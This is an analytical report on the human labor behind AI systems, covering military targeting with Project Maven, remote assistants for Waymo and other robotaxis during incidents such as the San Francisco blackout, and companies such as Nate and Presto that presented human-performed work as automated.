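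An American analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder, summarizing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's software was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. As at Uruzgan, the person with the crucial knowledge did not make the decision. The military reviewed the building several times afterward without correcting the entry. An officer who relied on that database would have seen the site listed as a naval facility, whether the check took 20 seconds or an hour.

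Other safeguards might have exposed the error. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether commanders used it. The targeting platform also displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

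Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the school strike in Minab, Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said planners would have selected the complex in advance, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to Erfan's summary, an internal Pentagon review blamed old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. These accounts can all be partly true, because software can recommend a site based on a record that people failed to update.

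In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what review follows. A reviewer's power to reject a target is much more useful if those reports reach the reviewer.

### Where the saved time went

Supporters of these systems argue that faster software leaves people more time for difficult judgments. Cooper said AI tools sift through data so leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react."

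Software that suggests targets could let analysts approve more of them without judging each one less carefully. Suppose an analyst needs 50 minutes to gather the information on a target and ten minutes to judge it, and software reduces the gathering to five minutes. At the old pace of one target an hour, the analyst could spend 55 minutes on judgment. At four an hour, each target would still get the original ten minutes. At ten an hour, each would get one minute. The targeting officer's estimate of 80 decisions an hour instead of 30 therefore doesn't prove that judgment got worse, since most of the time saved may have come from clerical work.

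There is little evidence that armies have used the time AI saves for judgment. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended the brief checks by saying that officers should save their time for targets who are senior commanders. The investigation doesn't report how long reviews of those targets took, but it describes one strike on a brigade commander for which the army authorized about 300 civilian deaths without knowing his exact location. When the number of attacks fell, another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

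The United States also cut the staff who specialized in some of the hardest judgments. It had opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to reduce civilian harm, but the Pentagon dissolved that mission before the Iran war, ProPublica reported. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an AI assistant that the Pentagon developed to speed up the remaining work. Targeting specialists were already scarce before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017, according to The Decoder.

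Results from the field offer no clear support either. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examines Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to a summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Minimum deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. But shortly before Maven was introduced, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the conditions for strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the new rules.

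## Robotaxis and their remote assistants

An analyst who uses Maven approves or rejects targets that software suggests. Robotaxis partly reverse these roles. The car sends a question to a remote assistant, and the car's software accepts or rejects the answer. Most of what outsiders know about these exchanges comes from the companies, especially letters that seven of them sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the assistants at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from beginning to end and Waymo's agents do not follow a car.

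### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo car comes to a construction site where the cones don't clearly show which lane is closed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the software can send a person a question about which lane the cones block. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software may do this even when it could continue confidently. The request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question.

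The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what its sensors detect, and can rewind to see how the situation arose. Some of the car's requests need only a yes or no. For harder ones, the agent can mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car was in the way of a truck on a narrow, blocked street. The agent guided the car onto a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to let the truck through.

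The car's software checks the agent's advice against current sensor data and can follow it, wait or reject it. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds," and that the software usually resolves the problem itself before the agent answers. The agent then returns to a common pool and takes the next request from any car. If a car still can't move, Waymo sends roadside staff to collect it.

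Waymo did not design remote assistance to prevent collisions, which happen too quickly for a remote agent to intervene. When one of its cars braked but still struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

Even after a collision, an assistant may be too late to intervene. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's competitor in San Francisco, dragged a woman 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Fortune (2024) reported that by the time a three-second video reached the assistants in Arizona, the car had misclassified the crash as a side collision and begun to pull over. An internal investigation could not establish exactly what the assistants saw.

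Remote assistants have some control once a car asks for help, but very little before then. They can't notice a problem that the software has missed, because they aren't yet watching the car.

### Where advice becomes driving

Tesla's remote operators can control its cars as well as give advice. Tesla's letter lists commands that move a car a short distance forward or backward, change its destination or reboot its systems. If everything else fails, an operator may drive the car remotely, which is called teleoperation. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. None of the other six companies reported allowing teleoperation as part of its service.

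Waymo has a tool for moving cars that stop in a travel lane on a high-speed road. A specially trained human agent can prompt the car to move a short distance onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo doesn't consider this remote driving, and as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

Tesla argues that direct control gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for field staff or a first responder. It could also help a passenger in danger. In May 2026, two vandals attacked a stopped Waymo in San Francisco with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that for about ten minutes he could neither honk the horn nor get customer service to move the car. A remote driver might have gotten him away, at some risk of hitting the people around the car.

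The main objections to remote driving concern security and delay. Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody, including an intruder, can steer or brake them remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 4.4 feet at 10 mph and less than a foot at 2 mph. Tesla's speed limit therefore reduces the danger considerably, but a car at 10 mph can still injure a pedestrian. Remote driving also requires one operator for each moving car, so clearing a street full of stalled vehicles would be slow.

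### Cruise's two staffing figures

Cruise's staffing became public after the October 2023 accident, when the company had taken its cars off the road. *Interesting GM Cruise robotaxi statistic*, a forum post by the user intercst, quotes a New York Times report that Cruise had 400 cars and 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and that workers stepped in every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, gave a different impression, writing that cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time in complex urban environments. A spokesperson said there was typically one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and one remote help session every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

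The staffing figures are compatible because they count different people. With all 400 cars in service, Cruise would have needed 20 to 27 assistants on duty. Covering every shift around the clock would take 100 to 135 employees, at most about a third of a worker per car. The rest of the 1.5 workers per car, more than one per car, must have had other jobs, such as cleaning, charging, repairing or retrieving the cars.

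The other figures are also consistent with each other. At an assumed average of 12 mph, four to five miles takes 20 to 25 minutes. If a car received help for 2 to 4 percent of that time, a session lasted between 24 seconds and a minute. An assistant with 15 cars that each needed help 2 percent of the time would be busy 30 percent of the time. With 20 cars at 4 percent, the assistant would be busy 80 percent of the time, which is above the level where several studies found that operators perform worse.

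The spokesperson said cars often started these sessions before it was clear they would need help. Vogt said the intervention rate was already so low that reducing it further would save little money. A company may therefore keep a fairly high rate simply because the assistants are cheap, so the rate alone doesn't show how well its cars could manage without them.

### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes less than Cruise eventually did, but its count of on-duty agents can be used to estimate the agent time available per ride and per mile. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 70 × 168 × 60 = 705,600 minutes a week. That is about 1.8 minutes for each of 400,000 weekly rides, or about 10.6 seconds for each of four million weekly miles. Both figures are upper limits on the time agents spend assisting vehicles, because they include time spent waiting for requests.

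| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 400 | 3,000 |
| Operations workers per vehicle | 1.5 | Not published |
| Vehicles per assistant on duty | 15 to 20 | About 43 |
| Miles per session | 4 to 5 | Withheld |
| Share of driving time with remote help | 2 to 4% | Withheld |
| Assistant time per mile | 6 to 12 seconds of help, at 12 mph | At most 10.6 seconds, including waiting |

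Neither the staffing ratio nor the last row of the table establishes that Waymo needs less human help than Cruise did. Waymo appears to have less than half as many assistants per vehicle, but its figure of 43 vehicles per assistant includes parked cars, while Cruise may have counted only cars on the road. The figure in the last row depends on how much of their working time Waymo's agents spent helping cars. If they spent half of it, the figure would be about five seconds per mile, slightly below Cruise's range. If they spent nearly all of it, Waymo would be well within that range. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen substantially but doesn't say by how much.

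Waymo has 70 remote agents on duty at any moment, a figure that KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported as the total number it employs. Because agents work in shifts, the whole workforce is probably about five times as large. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The agents who handle collisions and other emergencies are all in the United States.

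The fleet has grown since February. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles across 15 metropolitan areas in October. Waymo has not published a newer count of agents. If there were still 70, each would cover 57 to 64 vehicles. Keeping the February ratio would take 93 to 105 agents.

### Work outside the control room

Remote assistants are only a small part of the staff. Waymo's letter to Markey also lists mechanics, electricians, security guards, facilities managers, people who prepare the cars for passengers, and professional drivers who test the technology. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a depot worker describes finding human feces in the back seats. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) links such messes to the absence of a driver who would discourage bad behavior.

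*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarizes two papers by Leah Kaplan and colleagues on what happens to a taxi driver's work when the taxi has no driver. One, from 2026, draws on occupational data, observations, interviews and archives, and finds that some tasks spread across several jobs, others combine into a new or larger job, and some jobs exist only to support the automation.

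Waymo has split up some of a taxi driver's work, combined tasks from different jobs and created new work. A taxi driver would notice a spill and clean it up, and would tell a passenger who had left something behind. At Waymo, a remote agent may check the cabin through a camera, and a depot worker cleans it. The emergency agents combine tasks that different people used to do, including talking to police, collecting data for regulators and arranging a tow. Testing and calibrating the sensors is new work.

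The other paper, from 2024, estimates how many jobs would remain if robotaxis replaced conventional taxis. Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston based their models on observations of commercial services, documents and interviews with 27 experts. In the models, the switch cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent, and the remaining jobs tended to pay better. These estimates depend on assumptions about staffing and are not a count of jobs already lost.

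By this estimate, a robotaxi service needs 24 to 43 workers for every 100 in a conventional taxi service. Few of them are likely to be remote assistants. If a human driver needs half an hour per ride, including the trip to the pickup, Waymo's 1.8 agent-minutes are only 6 percent of that. Most of the remaining labor is probably in depots and on the road, where it grows with the number of vehicles and rides even if the cars no longer need remote assistance.

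Some of the work falls on people the company does not pay. Los Angeles firefighters opened the door of a robotaxi to check on a sleeping passenger, whom a taxi driver would have woken, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026). When a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, argues that first responders are effectively subsidizing the technology.

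### The Markey investigation

Markey asked the seven companies how often cars used remote assistance and how often a person's input changed what the car did. All seven withheld the figures. Waymo and May Mobility called them confidential business information, and Waymo warned that releasing them would reveal its engineering progress and expansion plans to competitors. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles, although its published figures allow an estimate.

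Markey's office argues that frequent remote help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo replied that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the software resolves most of them itself. That is a good reason not to publish the number alone, but Waymo could also publish how many requests an agent answered, how many answers changed the car's plan and how long the cars waited.

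Motional, another of the seven, reported that about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share fell to about 6 percent after improvements in lane changing and avoidance. This suggests that software can take over a large category of requests. But Motional did not report its total number of sessions, so it is unclear whether its assistants have less work or different work.

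The report also criticizes transmission delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's was 150 for its American centers and 250 for those abroad. These differences matter for remote driving, but they matter less when a person needs several seconds to read and answer a question, and a shortage of agents can add minutes to the wait.

Working conditions vary more than these delays do. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's assistants work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo measures its assistants' accuracy and handling time. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certification until they complete more training. No company published its error rate.

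### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo without passengers stopped in Austin for a school bus that was picking up students. The bus was facing the other way, with its red lights flashing and its stop signs extended. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the signs were still out.

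Nobody was hurt, and the other five vehicles that passed the stopped bus had human drivers. But the car had initially acted correctly, and it broke the law after a remote agent advised it. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not include the reason for the agent's answer.

Markey's report presents the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is more plausible when the software can check the advice itself. For example, it can detect a cyclist and refuse a path that would hit them. But the software asks an agent whether a bus has its signals on because it can't reliably tell, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. In this incident, the car could still have waited, or the software could have asked a second agent when the car's cameras suggested that the first was wrong.

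The office also asked whether the agent had an American driver's license and whether a slow connection had contributed. The NTSB has not answered either question, but the agent was in Michigan, which makes foreign licensing and distance less likely explanations. Moving all of Waymo's agents to the United States would not have prevented this error.

Software had caused similar violations earlier. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then continue, and updated the software on November 17, 2025. The formal recall covered 3,067 vehicles and came a month before the agent's mistake. Correcting the car's own driving would not necessarily prevent a mistake like the agent's. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another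 Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on March 25.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for a response.

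*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) combines the city's records with figures from Waymo. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. KQED and others mistakenly reported about 1,500 as the number of cars. In 96 percent of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone retrieving it, leaving about 64 in which it did not. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders had to move two cars, but city records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

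The 96 percent would include a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove on, so those stoppages may not have been brief. Waymo has not told the city how long they lasted. Even at two minutes each, they would total 53 hours.

The first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo in the way, and firefighters had to move it to let other units through. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire unit in Chinatown, although the city had twice messaged the company to avoid the area. Stalled cars blocked buses and other transit vehicles in at least seven incidents, one of which lasted 41 minutes.

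The city could not reliably reach anyone who could help. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the 911 center was receiving about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. In June 2025, five earlier calls to the hotline had taken 38 minutes without an effective response. A California rule that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

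### Why the backlog grew

The queue model for a fixed fleet explains how ordinary staffing can fail so quickly. If Waymo had 70 agents in December, as it did in February, and each answer took a minute, they could have answered one question from each of the 829 cars in about 12 minutes, but only if no car elsewhere needed help. The cars crossed an average of more than eight dark signals each, however, and each signal could prompt another request. Some agents may also not have been certified to answer.

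In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that waiting robotaxis also blocked one another, and pointed out that clearing such a jam may require helping particular cars first. A system that handles each car separately may not account for this. Smith also speculated that poor methods of ranking and assigning requests could make delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would.

Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over, but the cars already on the road did not clear immediately, and the city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m.

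Afterward, Waymo gave its cars more information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively." This reduces requests to agents by removing some human checks. The change may well be safe, since Waymo reported no incidents at the 7,000 signals its cars crossed, but it hasn't said how many of those crossings an agent confirmed. The human checks worked with a small fleet, and Waymo cut them back when a larger fleet produced more requests than its agents could answer.

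Waymo told city supervisors in March that it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents and had trained hotline workers better. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo had also created a system for ranking urgent problems. Waymo did not say how many people it had added or when its capacity would increase, and it would not commit to feeding the city's warnings about emergency scenes directly into its software.

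Zoox, another robotaxi company that answered Markey, says it monitors how busy its remote assistants are and can reduce the number of robotaxis in service when the assistants have too much to do. Oversight capacity can therefore limit the size of the working fleet. This approach could have kept more cars from getting stuck, though it would not have rescued those that already were.

### A car that waits in traffic

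Smith argues that such waiting affects how regulators should classify a car. The engineering organization SAE International defines levels of driving automation. At level 3, the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over when asked. At level 4, the car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" on its own, for example by pulling over safely. Waymo calls its cars level 4.

Smith accepts that classification if a car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better description. Smith has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, so that stopping just anywhere would not qualify.

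Waymo's agent never takes over the driving, whereas a level 3 driver must when asked. A defender of Waymo could add that a stationary car is less likely to hit somebody. But this doesn't help an ambulance stuck behind the car. Aurora told Markey that if nobody answers a request for any reason, its truck will perform a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo described a similar response to a lost connection. During the blackout, however, a car could be connected and still wait a long time because every agent was busy. The result of Smith's test depends on what the car does while it waits.

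### July 4, 2026

San Francisco had another traffic jam after crowds gathered for Independence Day fireworks, this time with the traffic signals apparently working. The fireworks were launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Afterward, dozens of Waymos got stuck in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some were stuck for so long that tow trucks had to remove them. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that idling cars ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours.

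Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Many people in the area also reported losing cell phone service. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has studied automated vehicles for more than 20 years, told ABC7 that a car without a connection cannot get help. He also said that Waymo has only a few dozen assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. This would be the same shortage as in December, but how much the shortage contributed is uncertain because Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times for July 4.

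A car with a dead battery or no signal needed a tow truck or a field worker, and either would have had to get through the same traffic. Neither more remote assistants nor Waymo's software update for dark intersections would have helped it. Waymo might have avoided the problem by keeping its cars out of the area or withdrawing them before the crowds left.

Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points out that crowds also contributed to the gridlock, as more people than expected had come to the city, many in their own cars. Uber, whose drivers compete with Waymo in San Francisco, wrote to the city blaming Waymo's cars for several obstructions. Mayor Daniel Lurie told the state's transportation secretary that robotaxis had stopped in travel lanes and brought traffic to a standstill, and asked for rules requiring companies to prove they can handle such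 events before deploying their cars. Waymo replied that it had successfully served the Super Bowl, World Cup games and other large events.

Both episodes happened where Waymo had years of experience. New cities bring more situations that its software cannot handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### The crash record

Waymo told Markey that in their first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than people driving in the same areas. For San Francisco, it puts the reduction at 88 percent. In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo also reports fewer crashes that cause any injury or set off an airbag.

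This record covers the whole system, including the assistants. But the assistants do not watch the road, so the cars' sensors and software are mostly responsible for avoiding collisions. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber relied on an operator's attention to make up for software that could not yet drive safely. Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars can drive safely on ordinary days with one agent for every 43 vehicles.

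Crash statistics do not include the harm done when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and makes it arrive late. On an ordinary day, such delays probably do much less harm than the avoided crashes would have done. An earthquake could change that balance, because San Francisco would need clear roads for fire engines and evacuations while a much larger fleet might be requesting remote assistance. Waymo gives the state regulator detailed reports on its stoppages but claims that they are confidential. San Francisco has asked the regulator to reject that claim so that the city can see where the cars stopped and for how long.

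## Services sold as AI but performed by people

Robotaxi companies acknowledge that people help their cars. Other companies have said that software did a job by itself when people were doing much or all of it. Two American start-ups, Nate and Presto, are the best-documented cases, because regulators quoted their internal messages.

### Nate

Nate was a shopping app. A customer who found a pair of sneakers on a retailer's website could press one button, and the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the purchase. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million. One investor presentation described the app as "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere."

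In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Saniger, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked him in February 2020 how often a human needed to get involved. Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most. The SEC alleges that people, including contract workers overseas, were completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, the month a second funding round closed, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero."

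In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Nate used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center, and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate, calling the data a trade secret. According to the SEC, he also had engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave them potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete those investors' later orders. In the fall of 2021, Nate began to process a significant share of orders with bots, simple programs that worked only on particular websites.

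A news report questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. Saniger reportedly answered that people handled only payment risk, data labeling, training and certain "edge cases," according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly their entire investment. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 both cases were still at an early stage, with a conference in the criminal case set for November 5.

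### Presto

Presto Automation's Presto Voice takes orders at drive-thru restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), software in the company's own version turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software read the confirmation back. The system could not process any order without the worker. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70 percent of orders.

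Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95 percent. The figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in by a worker in India still counted as non-intervention. This measure is useful to a restaurant manager who wants to know how often kitchen staff must stop to take an order, but investors also needed to know about the workers abroad, whom Presto hired, trained and supervised. The reported rate was too high even by its own definition. Presto later disclosed that the average for its own technology was 85 percent.

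Several executives objected internally. One wrote in January 2023 that investors were hearing about 95 percent accuracy without learning that "AI is doing NONE of the work." That August, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*, Presto still said its product took over 95 percent of orders "without any human intervention."

After learning that the SEC was investigating, Presto disclosed the off-site workers and said they were there to ensure accuracy. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC took Presto's cooperation and poor finances into account and did not fine it, but ordered it to stop violating the law. A group of investors had just bought the company's assets, and Presto (2025) said the business would continue as a private company.

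### Just Walk Out

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out technology, customers take what they want and leave, and cameras and sensors work out the bill. In April 2024, a claim spread online that the system was a large group of people in India watching shoppers. The claim grew out of a report published 11 months earlier by The Information, a technology news site. In *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024), The Information complained that the viral version had distorted its work, which had reported that in mid-2022 more than 1,000 people in India labeled images and videos to train the software and double-checked some transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50.

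Amazon published its reply on April 17, 2024, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports*. It denied that the technology relied on human reviewers "watching from afar" and said its employees labeled and annotated shopping data but did not watch live video to generate receipts. Amazon had earlier disputed how many workers The Information reported were involved, but acknowledged that the workers validated some transactions.

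These accounts are compatible if the software drafted the bill and a person checked recorded video when it was unsure. Amazon's denial covers live viewing, but a person can check a recording before the receipt goes out. One full basket could need several reviews, so the 700 reviews do not necessarily mean that people checked 70 percent of purchases. They do show that Amazon needed at least 14 times as much checking as it had aimed for. None of these accounts gives the number of reviews that changed a bill, which would show how much the software depended on them.

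The figures are also old. Just Walk Out operated in more than 140 shops and other locations owned by outside companies in April 2024, and Amazon has since put the number at over 360. The 2022 review rate is poor evidence of how much human checking those locations need today.

### Humanoid robots

*Behind the Curtain*, a Social Science Research Council essay by a researcher who spent a year in a robotics lab, describes two events where people controlled robots. At a technology conference, a humanoid robot hugged a speaker at his request. An operator wearing a virtual reality headset, hidden from the audience, controlled its every movement. At a robot race, four engineers worked around one of the robots, but the event's camera showed only the robot. Two of them supported a frame that would catch it if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control.

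Promotional videos often don't disclose whether a robot is acting autonomously or a person is controlling it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from six robot makers. Three, all from the company Figure, were labeled as showing autonomous action, one was partly labeled, five had no label, and one was not checked. Without a label, viewers cannot tell whether a person was controlling the robot, though a missing label is not evidence that someone was.

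The robotics company 1X has been more open about NEO, its household robot. Early buyers pay $20,000, according to 1X's *NEO Home Robot*. On its order page, *NEO*, 1X promises only "basic autonomy" at delivery. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee "can remotely supervise its actions." The Robot Report describes this employee more plainly as a teleoperator who guides the robot through the chore, which also helps it learn. Owners can keep the robot out of parts of the home and have people's faces blurred.

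heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that NEO's new hands were impressive but that it still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores. Disclosing that operators exist therefore leaves a buyer with a practical question, which is how many of the chores will need one.

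### What the workers were doing

Reports about "fake AI" often conflate the three kinds of work that Tubaro and colleagues distinguished. There are several kinds of evidence for telling them apart.

| | Doing the task | Correcting some cases | Producing training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the staff stop working** | The service stops | Difficult cases wait or go out with errors | The service continues but improves more slowly |
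| **When they act** | Before the customer gets a result, every time | Before or after the result, in some cases | Usually after the result, or on data from no real customer |
| **Most useful record** | Who entered each order | How often a reviewer changed the result | Whether later versions need less help |
| **Example** | Presto's original version | Checks of Just Walk Out transactions | Labeling of Just Walk Out video |

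In October 2021, a natural disaster in the Philippines created a backlog of Nate purchases, and Saniger had an employee set up a backup call center in Romania, according to the indictment as quoted by PhilSTAR Life. The backlog suggests that the contractors were completing most purchases themselves, since orders would have arrived on time if they had only been labeling data, and most would have gone through if they had handled only edge cases.

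Outsiders without internal records can compare how many workers a company has with how many purchases it handles. Suppose an app employs 300 people who can each complete 100 purchases a day, or 30,000 in total. If only 5 percent of purchases needed a person, the app would need 600,000 purchases a day to keep them busy. An investor who knows that the app handles far fewer can conclude that people do more of the work than the company admits.

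A successful demonstration is much weaker evidence, because a hidden person can produce the same result. Speed can help distinguish software from people. Saniger told one investor that an order took ten seconds on average, but the SEC says manual processing took substantially longer. An investor could have placed a few dozen orders at once, from accounts that Nate did not recognize, and timed them. Software would probably have handled them at about the same speed as a single order, while a call center would have fallen behind.

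A survey of 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies found no evidence of AI in 40 percent of them. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) cites this as a sign of how often companies conceal human labor, but the survey does not show how many of the start-ups relied on hidden workers, because a company without AI may use ordinary software. The paper also gives more direct evidence from Madagascar, where workers on day and night shifts watched the feeds from supposedly AI-powered security cameras and reported anything unusual.

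A NEO operator who folds the laundry finishes the chore and also produces a recording that can be used to train the robot. A company can therefore truthfully say that its workers train the AI, even if they also do the job it sells.

### What outsiders misjudge

A false automation rate leads people to credit software with results that workers produced. In January 2022, a Presto executive wrote that with humans in the loop "accuracy is not a major concern." Suppose 2 percent of a restaurant's orders are wrong and hidden workers correct 90 percent of the software's mistakes. The software alone would get 20 percent wrong. A restaurant chain that attributed the 2 percent to the software would see no danger in a plan to remove the workers, although errors would rise tenfold.

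Mistaking a person's work for the software's could be more serious with a robot. If an operator guides the robot safely around a child during a demonstration, the buyer sees how careful the operator is but gets no evidence that the robot's software would notice the child.

Buyers also misjudge how private these services are. An online purchase normally requires a name, an address and payment details, so Nate's contractors presumably handled information that customers thought only software would process. Household robots could expose much more. Their defenders argue that people already let housekeepers and electricians into their homes, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. That comparison fits NEO, which a person operates only at the owner's request, better than it fits a robot with a secret operator. Even if the owner consents to an operator,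 a hacker who broke into the robot could watch the family.

A service that depends on people also has less spare capacity than its customers may expect. Software can often handle a busy week with more computers, but a call center has to hire and train more people. Prosecutors say that Saniger ordered the bots as the holiday shopping season approached. A retailer that believed Nate's claims about its AI would have had no reason to ask how many workers were available in December.

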